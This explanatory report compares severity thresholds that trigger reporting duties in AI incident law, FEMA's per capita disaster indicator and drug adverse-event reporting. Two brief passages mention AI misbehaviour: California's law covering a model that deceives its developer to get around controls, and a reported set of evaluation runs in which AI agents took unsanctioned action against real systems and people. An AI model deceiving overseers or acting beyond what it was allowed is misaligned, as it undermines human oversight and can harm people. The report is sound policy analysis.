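# Severity thresholds that trigger legal duties after AI incidents

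## What a severity threshold is and what it is for

A severity threshold is the level or kind of harm at which a legal duty begins. Older thresholds apply to hospitals, airlines and drug makers. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written thresholds for artificial intelligence into laws that require AI companies to report sufficiently severe incidents to a public authority.

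Suppose, then, that an AI system has done harm. Must its maker tell the government?

Two laws can treat the same event differently. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. They place it below California's main numerical threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU AI Act has no such number. It covers "serious harm to a person's health", and the researchers note that developers have no measurable standard for "serious". If both laws cover the system, its developer probably would not have to report the breach in California but would have to judge for itself whether to report it in the EU.

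### The parts of a trigger

Lawyers call the condition that starts a legal duty its trigger. The amount of harm is only one part of the trigger, which also specifies which harms count, how closely the AI system must be tied to the harm, what the company must know before the time limit for reporting starts, and who decides whether these conditions are met.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a 2024 OECD paper by Perset and Aranda, draws on more than 30 legal and technical frameworks. It lists physical, psychological, reputational, economic and environmental harm, as well as harm to the public interest and to human rights. Statutes rarely cover the whole list. California's excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares, for example, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Some harms are also left out because nobody has built a scale for them. When Gomez and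 colleagues scored two cases, one of psychological harm from chatbots and one of sexualised deepfakes, neither reached "severe" in any single category, although regulators had plainly treated both as severe. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit the scales. Both cases also scored just below "severe" in several categories, and the scales had no rule for adding the scores together.

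A cut-off can be a number, which is easy to apply but ignores incidents just below it, or a word like "serious", which adapts to the case but which two honest companies may read differently. The EU's rules on technology failures in finance fall somewhere in between, with several modest numbers side by side: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states, and more than €100,000 in losses. With any cut-off, somebody must also decide what counts as one incident. A single failure that injures 60 people in one afternoon clears a cut-off of 50, but it may not if it injures them one at a time over a year. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count incidents among the field's unanswered questions.

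Causal tests run from very loose to fairly strict. In drug safety, a harmful event can be reportable whether or not the drug caused it. The EU AI Act covers harm to which a system "directly or indirectly" leads. California excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". Such a test can exclude very serious harm. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten incidents, including one in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user, who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this incident at the first step because the AI system might have helped detect the attacker but had no part in causing the attack. The rule is reasonable, but it meant that the severity of the shooting was never assessed. The criteria also excluded an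 alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A drafter therefore has to settle what a company should do when the cause is unknown, which will be common in the first days after an incident.

California gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and much less where death or injury is imminent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York gives 72 hours. Another firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explains that a determination that an incident has occurred is one of the events that can start that period. A company can discover a problem on Monday and determine three weeks later that it was legally an incident, so if a law counted only from determination, a slow internal investigation would postpone the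 deadline.

For AI incidents, the company usually judges whether a threshold has been met, since it holds the records. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which the early signs of danger are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. Even a candid company may be unable to tell whether an incident has met the threshold. For example, a developer might discover the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In California the theft becomes reportable if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer knows about the theft but can't see what the thief does next, and the people who see the injury may not know that a stolen model caused it.

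A reporting duty can have a well-drafted trigger and still be hard to enforce. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) divide a reporting duty into four elements: a body that receives the report, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Their survey, which excludes the United States and China, found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. Nineteen state no consequence. Only six set a defined period, and many of the others use terms like "promptly" or "without undue delay", which don't specify when a report is late. Three provisions have both a deadline and a consequence, and two of those come from the EU.

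### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The word "incident" has no settled meaning in this field, and the disagreement affects what companies must report. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal protections, or property, communities or the environment. They define an AI hazard the same way, except that the system "could plausibly lead to" the harm. They therefore count a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard.

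The OECD definitions also grade incidents by severity. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health or something of comparable weight. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The definitions leave each jurisdiction to decide where "serious" begins, so a country that adopts the OECD wording in full still has to set its own threshold.

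Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, classify events differently. General-purpose AI means systems, such as large language models, that can do many kinds of task. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm, which they call a harm event, or one that could have caused harm but did not, which they call a near miss. They use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD does, to mean a flaw in the system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world.

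A near miss is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under Wei and Heim's. For example, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the digital keys that let software act on an account. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised harm as fairly low and the potential harm as severe or worse, and treated the event as a strong near miss. If a statute required companies to report "incidents" and used Wei and Heim's definition, Moltbook would have to report. If it used the OECD's, Moltbook could argue that it had nothing to report because nobody had come to harm.

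Lawmakers have mostly followed the OECD. The EU definition covers almost only realised harm, as does most of California's, though California also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, including the EU. This gap matters more now than it did when legislators began drafting. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A law that counts only realised harm covers such events only if someone is hurt or something is broken.

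### Two ways to set the line wrong

If lawmakers set a threshold too high, the authority will miss events it needs to know about, and if they set it too low, reviewers will get more reports than they can handle. Wei and Heim recommend a threshold that captures all or most of the new dangers that are useful for learning about safety, without overwhelming the system with reports of doubtful value.

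Choosing a threshold is hard because severe events are much rarer than less serious ones. Wei and Heim cite a study of a hospital in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. For every 1,000 such incidents, a threshold at major harm would produce fewer than ten reports to read, one that included minor harm would produce about 190, and one that included everything would produce 1,000. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow these proportions, and Wei and Heim put the point conditionally. But they also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events, so a low threshold could plausibly produce a great many reports in AI too.

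A threshold that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low. An office that gets too many reports can see the problem, but an office that gets three in a year cannot tell from the reports alone whether the year was safe or companies left incidents unreported.

Lawmakers can set more than one severity threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before the state's law, suggested that regulators could adjust reporting requirements over time and ask for more documentation as severity rises. Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice for severe incidents, which the company would later amend with the results of its investigation. Gomez and colleagues' criteria have three possible outcomes: escalate the case for international coordination, send an alert, or discard it. Of the ten incidents they scored, five qualified for escalation, two qualified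 for an alert, and three were discarded. Because they scored only ten cases and did so themselves, the results cannot show that the alert level is set correctly, though they do show that some incidents, including the Moltbook exposure, met the criteria for an alert but not for escalation.

### Help, learning and blame

How serious each error is depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold can release help to people who cannot cope alone, give early warning of a danger, or identify someone to hold responsible.

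Wei and Heim argue that learning and accountability make conflicting demands on a reporting system. Learning benefits from reports of near misses, doubtful cases, and mistakes that the reporter could have hidden, while assigning blame requires a proven cause and a clear line, because a penalty follows. If one office tries to do both, the prospect of a penalty discourages candid reports. American aviation separates the two tasks. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports of safety problems and removes the names, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when American railways copied it, only 23 of some 800 companies joined. Accountability may also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general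 reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because they deterred careless practice.

Drug reporting is mainly for learning, which is why it can work without proof of cause. A regulator looking for an unknown side effect wants the doubtful cases, since the pattern may lie in them. The AI laws are harder to classify. Reports under California's law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from its public records act, which suits a system built for warning. But AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, records that the law also carries civil penalties for violations. New York's reports go to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which is a regulator. Neither state has plainly chosen between warning and blame, and lessons from drug safety will apply to their laws only to the extent that the laws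 are meant to give warning.

Disaster aid serves the remaining purpose, the release of help. Severity here depends on how large the damage is relative to the means of the place that suffered it, much as in the OECD's definition of an AI disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides the estimated cost of public damage by the state's population and compares the result with a dollar figure, its per capita impact indicator. The figure helps FEMA decide what to recommend, and the President then decides whether to grant aid. FEMA's *Factors Considered When Evaluating a Governor's Request for a Major Disaster Declaration* (1999), the rule that put the figure into regulation, left presidential discretion unchanged. Federal law also forbids the government to refuse aid solely on the basis of an arithmetic formula, according to the agency's fact sheet *Disaster Declaration Criteria*.

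FEMA's damage figure creates no legal duty to report anything. A governor who wants federal money also has every reason to find and count the damage, while an AI company that would rather avoid a regulator's attention has some reason not to look. FEMA's long experience is therefore useful for learning how to measure harm against a population and what happens when officials rely on a single number, but it is a poor guide to getting a report out of a company that would prefer not to make one.

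## How US disaster aid uses damage per person

When a flood damages roads and public buildings, the state and its towns pay for the repairs unless the President declares a major disaster, in which case the federal government normally pays 75% of the eligible cost. The Stafford Act, which governs this aid, reserves it for disasters beyond the capabilities of the state and its local governments. Since 1986, FEMA has judged how much a state can manage alone mainly by using its per capita impact indicator.

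### From damage survey to decision

Local officials first estimate the cost of clearing debris and of damage to roads, schools and pumping stations, and the state adds up the totals. If the sum looks large enough, the state asks FEMA for a joint preliminary damage assessment, in which federal and state staff check the damage together and estimate the cost of repairs that have not yet been made. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012), the watchdog of FEMA's parent department, recommended that the agency revise the process to measure the size of a disaster more realistically.

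The per capita indicator counts only losses covered by a programme called Public Assistance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (2025), the programme covers debris removal, emergency protective measures and the rebuilding of facilities that belong to governments and some non-profit bodies. FEMA decides on help for households separately, without a per-person figure. Deaths and injuries count only toward the household programme, so a disaster that kills people but does little damage to public property, as a heat wave may, adds almost nothing to the per capita figure.

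The governor then asks the President for a declaration through FEMA. FEMA evaluates the request under a federal regulation, 44 CFR 206.48, and makes a recommendation to the President, who decides.

The regulation lists estimated cost first, followed by five other factors. Severe local damage can justify aid even where the statewide figure is low, and FEMA notes that it has seen local damage of tens or even hundreds of dollars per resident in such cases. FEMA subtracts insurance, including insurance that the owner was legally required to carry but did not. It considers other disasters in the previous twelve months, what the state spent on them, and whether another federal programme would meet the need better. It also takes into account the damage prevented by mitigation, because a state that has paid for strong building codes or flood defences suffers less damage and may fall short of the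 threshold as a result.

In practice the first factor matters most. FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020), a proposal to change the regulation, reports that 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014 had met the indicator. The other 95 received aid without meeting it. Because the count covers only successful requests, it doesn't show how often states met the indicator but were denied aid.

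FEMA can deny a request even when a state's damage exceeds the statewide threshold. Illinois counted $27.6 million of damage from storms in August 2026, against a threshold of $24.9 million (Szalinski, 2026, *Documents show state's disaster request met FEMA's threshold*). FEMA denied the request and did not say why. Four of the eight counties in the request, including Cook County, fell short of their own county thresholds. FEMA had also assessed the damage remotely, and the state had asked for an in-person check. Either fact might explain the denial, though Indiana had received a declaration for the same storms.

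Politics might also explain it. Szalinski cites a Politico analysis which found that 23% of requests from Democratic-led states were granted in President Trump's second term, compared with 89% from Republican-led states. Under the previous six administrations, including Trump's first, both groups had approval rates between 70% and 90%. Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) reports that an Associated Press analysis also found that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states. The ban on refusing aid solely because of a formula protects a state with an unusual disaster, but no equivalent rule protects a state that meets the formula and is refused.

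### Two states and one flood

Written out, the calculation is:

damage per resident = estimated eligible public cost ÷ state population

FEMA takes the population from the latest ten-yearly census. The indicator rose from $1.94 to $2.01 on 1 October 2026, after a 3.4% rise in consumer prices. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks federal notices, lists the Federal Register notice of the increase in *FEMA Patches Floodplain Review Glitch for Faster Disaster Recovery* (2026).

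At $2.01 per resident, Wyoming (population 576,851) reaches the indicator at about $1.16 million of damage, and California (population 39,538,223) reaches it at about $79.5 million. A flood that does $10 million of eligible damage would come to $17.34 per resident in Wyoming, more than eight times the indicator, but only about 25 cents in California, an eighth of the indicator. Wyoming would very probably get a favourable recommendation, while California would not on this factor.

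This is fair to California because its residents pay less per person than Wyoming's, even without federal aid. If Wyoming receives the normal 75%, it still has to pay $2.5 million, or $4.33 per resident. California pays the entire $10 million, or 25 cents per resident. Damage per person is therefore an adequate rough measure of the burden on a state treasury.

The statewide figure is a much worse measure of damage in the flooded area. If a flood caused $10 million in damage in a Californian county of 20,000 people, that would be $500 per county resident but only 25 cents per state resident. FEMA can recommend aid in such a case under the local-damage factor, but the regulation attaches no number to that factor. In a letter published by the National Governors Association, a coalition of state and local bodies asked FEMA for a standard method of weighing local damage and for some explanation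 of how it does so now.

FEMA has a separate county indicator, which rose to $5.03 per resident in October 2026. According to FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator*, the agency uses it when deciding which areas a declaration should cover. The resulting dollar threshold is low in very small counties. Montana DES's *FY 2025 FEMA Cost Thresholds*, a table from the state's disaster office, lists a threshold of $6,678.80 for Carter County, which has 1,415 residents, based on the 2025 indicator of $4.72 per resident.

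Since 1999 FEMA has also expected at least $1 million of public damage in any major disaster, on the view that even the smallest states could absorb that much. It adjusts the per-person indicator for inflation every year but has never adjusted this minimum. With the indicator at $2.01, the minimum matters only in jurisdictions with fewer than about 497,500 people. Even Wyoming, the least populous state, has more than that, so the minimum affects only small territories such as Guam.

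FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets a different figure with a very similar name, $189 per resident for disasters declared during 2026. FEMA uses it after a declaration, when considering whether to recommend raising the federal share from 75% to as much as 90%. California would need about $7.5 billion in costs to reach it.

### Thirteen years at one dollar

FEMA chose $1 per person in 1986 because it seemed a reasonable portion of personal income for a state to contribute. The latest income figure it had, for 1983, was $11,687 per person. One dollar per person was also about 0.1% of state spending from general funds. The agency kept the threshold at $1 until 1999. Consumer prices rose 51% in that time, and personal income per person reached $28,675.

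In 1998 FEMA considered raising the indicator from $1 to $1.51 to catch up with inflation, but dropped the idea after hearing from state emergency officials. The 1999 regulation kept the indicator at $1 and adjusted it only for later inflation. FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds* lists the figures from $1.11 in fiscal year 2004 to $1.89 in fiscal year 2025, with a two-cent fall in 2010. (Federal fiscal years begin on 1 October of the year before.) The annual adjustments have kept the indicator's real value steady, but it had already lost a third of its original value before they began. By FEMA's calculation, the 2019 figure of $1.50 would have been $2.32 if the agency had adjusted the indicator from the start.

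Delaware's disaster aid threshold fell from about 0.063% of the state's budget in 1987 to about 0.032% in 2018. Any fixed sum in a statute, including the $1 billion in the state AI laws, will shrink in the same way unless legislators revise it.

Auditors noticed the gap long before FEMA acted on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, called for better criteria in *Disaster Assistance* (2001). GAO's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2012) counted 629 requests for declarations and 539 approvals in fiscal years 2004 to 2011. It concluded that the indicator was artificially low because it reflected neither the growth of personal income since 1986 nor thirteen years of inflation for which FEMA had not adjusted it. The same year, the inspector general found that roughly one-third of the preliminary damage assessments it reviewed would have fallen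 short of the indicator if FEMA had indexed it to consumer prices since 1983.

FEMA rejected the recommendation to update its indicators. According to a summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2012), the agency replied that the indicators clearly determined the severity of a disaster and that retroactive changes would affect the status of current disasters. The second reason is a good one for leaving open cases alone, but it doesn't apply to raising the figure for future disasters. FEMA proposed such an increase eight years later.

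### Attempts to raise the figure

Before that, in 2016 and 2017, FEMA put forward the idea of a "disaster deductible", a minimum amount of disaster-related spending that each state would have to meet before receiving money for permanent rebuilding. States could reduce the amount by investing in mitigation or insurance. FEMA withdrew the idea after pushback. It later explained that the deductible was based partly on a four-part index of each state's finances, and that state and local officials were uncomfortable with the complexity.

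Congress then ordered a review of the criteria in 2018, which led to the 2020 proposal. The proposal mainly changed two things. FEMA would first raise the base figure from $1.50 to $2.32 to make up for past inflation. It would then multiply that figure by an index of each state's total taxable resources, a Treasury estimate of all the income a state could tax, whether or not it does. The national average on this index is 100. Mississippi scored 65.5, so its indicator would have been $1.52, barely above the existing $1.50. Connecticut scored 136.8, so its indicator would have risen to $3.17.

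FEMA also wanted to use annual population estimates instead of the ten-year census. Nevada's population grew by 35% between 2000 and 2010, so by 2009 its threshold, still based on the 2000 census, was about $900,000 too low. Puerto Rico's threshold was too high because it had lost people. The proposal would also have raised the minimum threshold from $1 million to $1.535 million.

FEMA applied the new rules to the 585 disasters with Public Assistance in fiscal years 2008 to 2017. It estimated that 159 of them, or 27%, would not have been declared disasters, and that state and local governments and other applicants would have received about $209 million less a year.

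One of FEMA's three reasons for wanting fewer declarations was legal. The Stafford Act reserves aid for disasters beyond a state's capabilities, so FEMA argued that setting the indicator too low sends money to disasters that states could handle themselves. It noted that in sparsely populated states, a washed-out dirt road or damage to a single building could be enough to meet the indicator. This argument seems hard to rebut if $1 per person was the right amount in 1986, but FEMA chose that figure as a plausible share of income, without studying what states could bear.

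Another reason was staffing, as FEMA entered the 2017 hurricane season with nearly 30% of its workforce deployed on smaller disasters. As Hurricane Irma approached, it closed or transferred nine field offices and released 298 staff. Within 15 days, 182 of them were working on that season's major hurricanes, though two weeks is a long time after a hurricane.

FEMA's remaining reason was that states have little incentive to save or prepare for greater damage if federal money arrives at a low level of damage. It cited a 2015 GAO study of ten states, some of which had said they could manage without dedicated disaster reserves because the federal government generally covered most of the costs. The study is decent evidence that states rely on federal aid, but it doesn't measure how much more they would save if the threshold rose by 50%, and nobody has tested that.

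The 2020 proposal never became a rule. In April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, went much further in a draft internal memo, proposing a 400% increase in the state indicator in the short term. The Congressional Research Service looked at 76 disasters from 2024 for which FEMA had published damage reports and found that 53 of them (70%) would have fallen short of the raised indicator. It also expected only modest savings, because catastrophic disasters would qualify under almost any threshold, and FEMA committed about $33 billion to them in fiscal year 2024, compared with about $5 billion to all other disasters.

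The latest attempt came in May 2026 from the FEMA Review Council, which President Trump had appointed to rethink the agency. According to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*, the council recommended raising the indicator from $1.94 to $2.99, which would again account for inflation from 1986 to 1999. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports the council's own estimate that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the higher figure. Those disasters accounted for $1.5 billion, a little over $100 million a year. Excluding them would therefore save very little money, because small disasters are numerous but each cost little.

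The table applies each version to the two states. For the April 2025 memo, it uses five times the $1.89 then in force, which is a literal reading of a 400% rise.

| Version | Figure per resident | Wyoming's threshold | California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from October 2026 | $2.01 | $1.16 million | $79.5 million |
| 2020 proposal, with 2018 populations | $2.74 in Wyoming, $2.65 in California | $1.58 million | $104.8 million |
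| April 2025 memo | $9.45 | $5.45 million | $373.6 million |
| 2026 council | $2.99 | $1.72 million | $118.2 million |

In every row, the $10 million flood qualifies in Wyoming but not in California. The proposals would change the outcome for events closer to the threshold. A $90 million flood in California qualifies today but would not under any of the three proposals, while a $3 million storm in Wyoming would fail to qualify only under the memo.

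### The states' reply

NEMA (2021), the association of state emergency managers, accepted that the indicator had to change and called the thirteen-year gap an understandable concern. But it objected that FEMA's remedy shifted costs from the federal government to states and towns and did little to reduce the total cost of disasters. It wanted FEMA to reduce the risk of disasters instead of the number of declarations.

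FEMA's own accounts largely support this. They list the $209 million a year as a transfer, which is money that changes hands without altering the total available to society. The real savings would have been in administration, at about $63 million a year for FEMA and $8 million for applicants. Those savings are worthwhile, but the shift in who pays would have been much larger.

A second objection is that the threshold is applied to each disaster separately. In its formal comment, NEMA (2021) noted that states and localities handle the vast majority of disasters without asking for federal help, and it asked FEMA to count the cumulative cost of smaller, undeclared events. Five floods of $60 million each would cost California $300 million in a year, but none would reach the $79.5 million threshold. FEMA may consider disasters from the previous twelve months, and in 2018 Congress told it to give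 that history more weight, but the agency judged the existing wording flexible enough and changed only its internal guidance. A governor still can't work out in advance how much four earlier floods would help a request for aid after the fifth.

The tax-based index drew sharper disagreement. FEMA chose total taxable resources because the measure ignores political choices, so a state does not look poorer for keeping its taxes low. The National Governors Association objected in its letter that a state with above-average taxes has less room to raise more money, which the index does not account for. Such a state might have to raise taxes again to help people after a disaster. The index is a good measure of what a state could raise in principle, but it was not designed to measure how much more a state could raise at short notice, which was the governors' concern.

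California's emergency office, whose threshold would have risen by 88%, called the effect "untenable" in a comment reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Governor's Office of Emergency Services Issues Public Comment* (2021). The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) asked FEMA to withdraw the proposal until it had properly consulted states and localities. The governors' coalition asked for a long phase-in so that states could plan. These objections are partly procedural, but states had good reason to ask for time, because they had budgeted around a low threshold for decades. A correction that would have cost them 51 cents per resident in 1999 looked like a large cut by 2020. Adjusting the threshold for inflation from the first year would have avoided most of this dispute.

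The National League of Cities warned in *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026) that a higher threshold under the 2026 plan could make it harder for smaller and rural communities to qualify. Under a statewide average, small communities in populous states are the most exposed, because even ruinous local damage barely changes the average.

The council also proposed a "parametric" trigger, which would rely much less on damage surveys and set aid automatically from the measured force of the event, such as a hurricane's category, an earthquake's magnitude or the amount of rain. Money could arrive sooner, and nobody would have to agree on a damage estimate first. Critics quoted by Michigan Public doubt that FEMA could set fair triggers for every hazard and region. They say a weak storm can do great damage where roads and drains are old, and that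 poor and rural areas would suffer most from the mismatch. AI law has roughly similar duties that begin when a model behaves in a specified way, even if nobody has measured any harm yet.

It is uncertain whether any of this will happen. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) notes that FEMA has repeatedly suspended plans to change the criteria after heavy criticism, but that the executive branch could raise the indicator without new legislation. *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) reported in August that Hamilton, who drafted the 400% memo, had returned as FEMA's permanent administrator. Even so, the increase on 1 October was the usual inflation adjustment, seven cents.

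## How drug safety decides which events must be reported

Unlike a governor after a flood, a drug company usually gains nothing by telling the government about harm. Drug regulators still set a very low threshold for reporting. One patient's hospital stay can be enough to start a company's reporting clock, which is the time it has to report an event after learning of it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators. Its guideline E2A, agreed in 1994, covers drugs still in trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it the next year as *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995). A companion guideline, E2D, covers drugs already on sale. The European Medicines Agency published the newest revision as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in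 March 2026. The FDA adopted the same text that month as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026).

These guidelines do not bind American companies, but two federal regulations do. The one for clinical trials, 21 CFR 312.32, is eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, and the one for marketed drugs, 21 CFR 314.80, is eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.)

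### The decision, step by step

A company that hears of a possible problem with its drug works through five questions.

1. Did something bad happen to the health of a person taking the drug? If so, it is an adverse event, whatever the cause.
2. Was the event serious? It was if it had one of the outcomes on a fixed list, such as death or a hospital stay.
3. Was it unexpected? It was if the company's official description of the drug does not mention it.
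4. Is there a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it? Companies must answer this for trials and other studies. They skip it when a doctor or patient reports a problem with a marketed drug unprompted.
5. Which clock applies? In a trial, the company has 7 calendar days if the event killed the patient or put them at immediate risk of death, and 15 otherwise. For a marketed drug it has 15 days in either case.

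Companies normally put an event with a marketed drug in a periodic report, rather than an urgent one, if it is not serious or is serious but expected. They send periodic reports every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that. In a trial, such events ordinarily need no urgent report.

The first question, whether something is an adverse event, is deliberately broad. If someone taking a trial drug breaks a leg skiing or has an abnormal blood test, that is an adverse event. For marketed drugs, the term also covers overdose, withdrawal, abuse and a drug's failure to work. The later questions exclude nearly all the events that don't have to be reported, and none of these questions involves a minimum number of victims or a sum of money.

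### Six serious outcomes

An adverse event is serious if it results in any of the following.

- Death.
- A threat to life. The patient must have been at risk of dying from the event as it happened. A mild allergic reaction doesn't qualify on the ground that a worse one could have killed.
- Admission to hospital, or a longer stay for somebody already there.
- Persistent or significant disability, which the American rule for marketed drugs defines as a substantial disruption of a person's ability to lead a normal life.
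- A birth defect.
- An important medical event, which is the open category. It covers events that may jeopardise the patient or need treatment to prevent one of the other outcomes.

The guidelines and the American rules give the same examples of important medical events: intensive treatment in an emergency room or at home for an allergic narrowing of the airways, blood disorders or convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay, and the development of drug dependency. The drug dependency example is useful for AI law because emotional dependence was among the harms that did not fit Gomez and colleagues' scales.

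The open category corrects a weakness in the hospital criterion. One hospital may admit a patient for an asthma attack that another would treat for six hours before sending her home. On the hospital criterion alone, the attack would be serious only if she were admitted. FDA's *What is a Serious Adverse Event?*, a page for doctors and patients, advises them to check an emergency visit without admission against the other outcomes. However, deciding whether an event is "important" requires medical judgement, so two careful companies may disagree about events that involve none of the other five outcomes.

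In a trial, an event is serious if either the sponsor (usually the company) or the investigator (the doctor running the trial at that site) considers that it had one of these outcomes. The company therefore can't overrule an investigator who considers an event serious.

### Why a severe headache is usually not serious

Drug regulators use "severe" and "serious" to mean different things. Severity is the intensity of an event, on a scale such as mild, moderate and severe. Seriousness depends on what happened to the patient as a result. Of the two, only seriousness affects the duty to report.

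FDA's edition of E2A gives severe headache as an example of an intense event of fairly minor medical significance. A terrible headache that keeps someone in a dark room for a day and then passes is severe but not serious, whereas a mild stroke that causes slight weakness in one hand and two nights in hospital is serious. The headache would also have been serious if a doctor had admitted the patient to hospital for it.

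Outcomes make a better threshold than intensity because other people can check them. A hospital has a record of an admission, but the only way to measure a headache is to ask the person who has it. The term "severity threshold" is slightly misleading for drugs, because the threshold is a list of outcomes and doesn't depend on a doctor's rating of intensity.

### Unexpected means not yet on the label

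Regulators want urgent reports mainly to learn something new, so a company compares the event with a reference document. For a drug in trials, this is normally the investigator's brochure, which summarises what the company knows about the drug. For a marketed drug, it is the official labelling.

An event is unexpected if the document omits it or lists only a milder or more general version. If the label lists hepatitis, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected because it is more severe. If the label lists only strokes in general, a stroke caused by a travelling blood clot is unexpected because it is more specific. A company cannot call an event expected merely because the drug's chemistry made it predictable or because similar drugs cause it.

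EMA's revised text favours reporting in two doubtful cases. A company that isn't sure whether an event is expected should treat it as unexpected. A listed reaction that kills the patient also counts as unexpected, unless the label specifically mentions that it can be fatal.

The reporting threshold therefore changes as knowledge grows. If ten patients suffer the same reaction, each case needs an urgent report until the company adds the reaction to the document. An eleventh case after that can wait for the periodic report, even if the patient was just as ill. This rule is sensible for a system meant to discover unknown dangers, but it would be a poor one for establishing responsibility, since the eleventh patient's injury matters as much as the first's. A known reaction can also become more common, so a trial sponsor must separately report any clinically important rise in its rate.

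### The "reasonable possibility" test

In a trial, the sponsor must report a serious, unexpected event only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The American rule defines this as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship", which is much less than proof, and gives three examples of such evidence:

- a single case of something uncommon that drugs are well known to cause, such as liver injury or Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous blistering of the skin;
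- one or more cases of something that drugs do not commonly cause but that is rare among the people taking this one, such as a torn tendon;
- an aggregate analysis, which compares the rate of an event in the treated group with the rate in a control group.

Sponsors need the comparison for events that would happen without the drug. In a trial of a heart drug, some patients will have heart attacks whatever they take, so one more heart attack is not evidence against the drug.

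E2A interprets the test differently, to mean that the relationship "cannot be ruled out". Read literally, this would cover almost every event, because a doctor can rarely rule out a drug completely. But E2A also says there should be facts or arguments to suggest a causal link, and FDA's draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) treats the two standards as consistent. FDA issued the final version in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

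FDA acknowledges that its rule differs from E2A on who decides whether a drug is suspected. Under E2A, a case qualifies if either the reporting health professional or the sponsor suspects the drug. Under the American rule, the sponsor makes the judgement. The sponsor is better informed because it sees data from every site, while an investigator sees only a few patients, but it also has the most to lose if the drug is dangerous. FDA accepted that risk of bias when it tightened the causal test in 2010. It explained in the Federal Register (2010) that companies may have been sending too many reports with little reason to suspect the drug, which could delay the discovery of a real danger.

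When a doctor or patient contacts a company on their own initiative about an event involving a marketed drug, regulators assume that somebody suspects the drug, even if the person doesn't mention a cause. The company must therefore report a serious, unexpected event without assessing whether the drug caused it. The causal test still applies if the company learned of the event from a study it ran or a programme in which it collected information from patients, because events can come up there without anyone suspecting the drug.

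Under both American rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the event, and the company may deny that it did.

### What a report must contain

Under the revised E2D, a company can report a case only once it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug, and an adverse event or another reportable observation, such as an overdose. A diagnosis and medical history can follow later, but the company must try to get them.

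A patient or reporter is identifiable if there is enough information to show that they are a real person. The patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can stay anonymous. A message that "twenty patients" had seizures is not yet a case because it describes no particular patient, but the company should follow up for details. A complaint from a social media account with only a username is not yet a case either.

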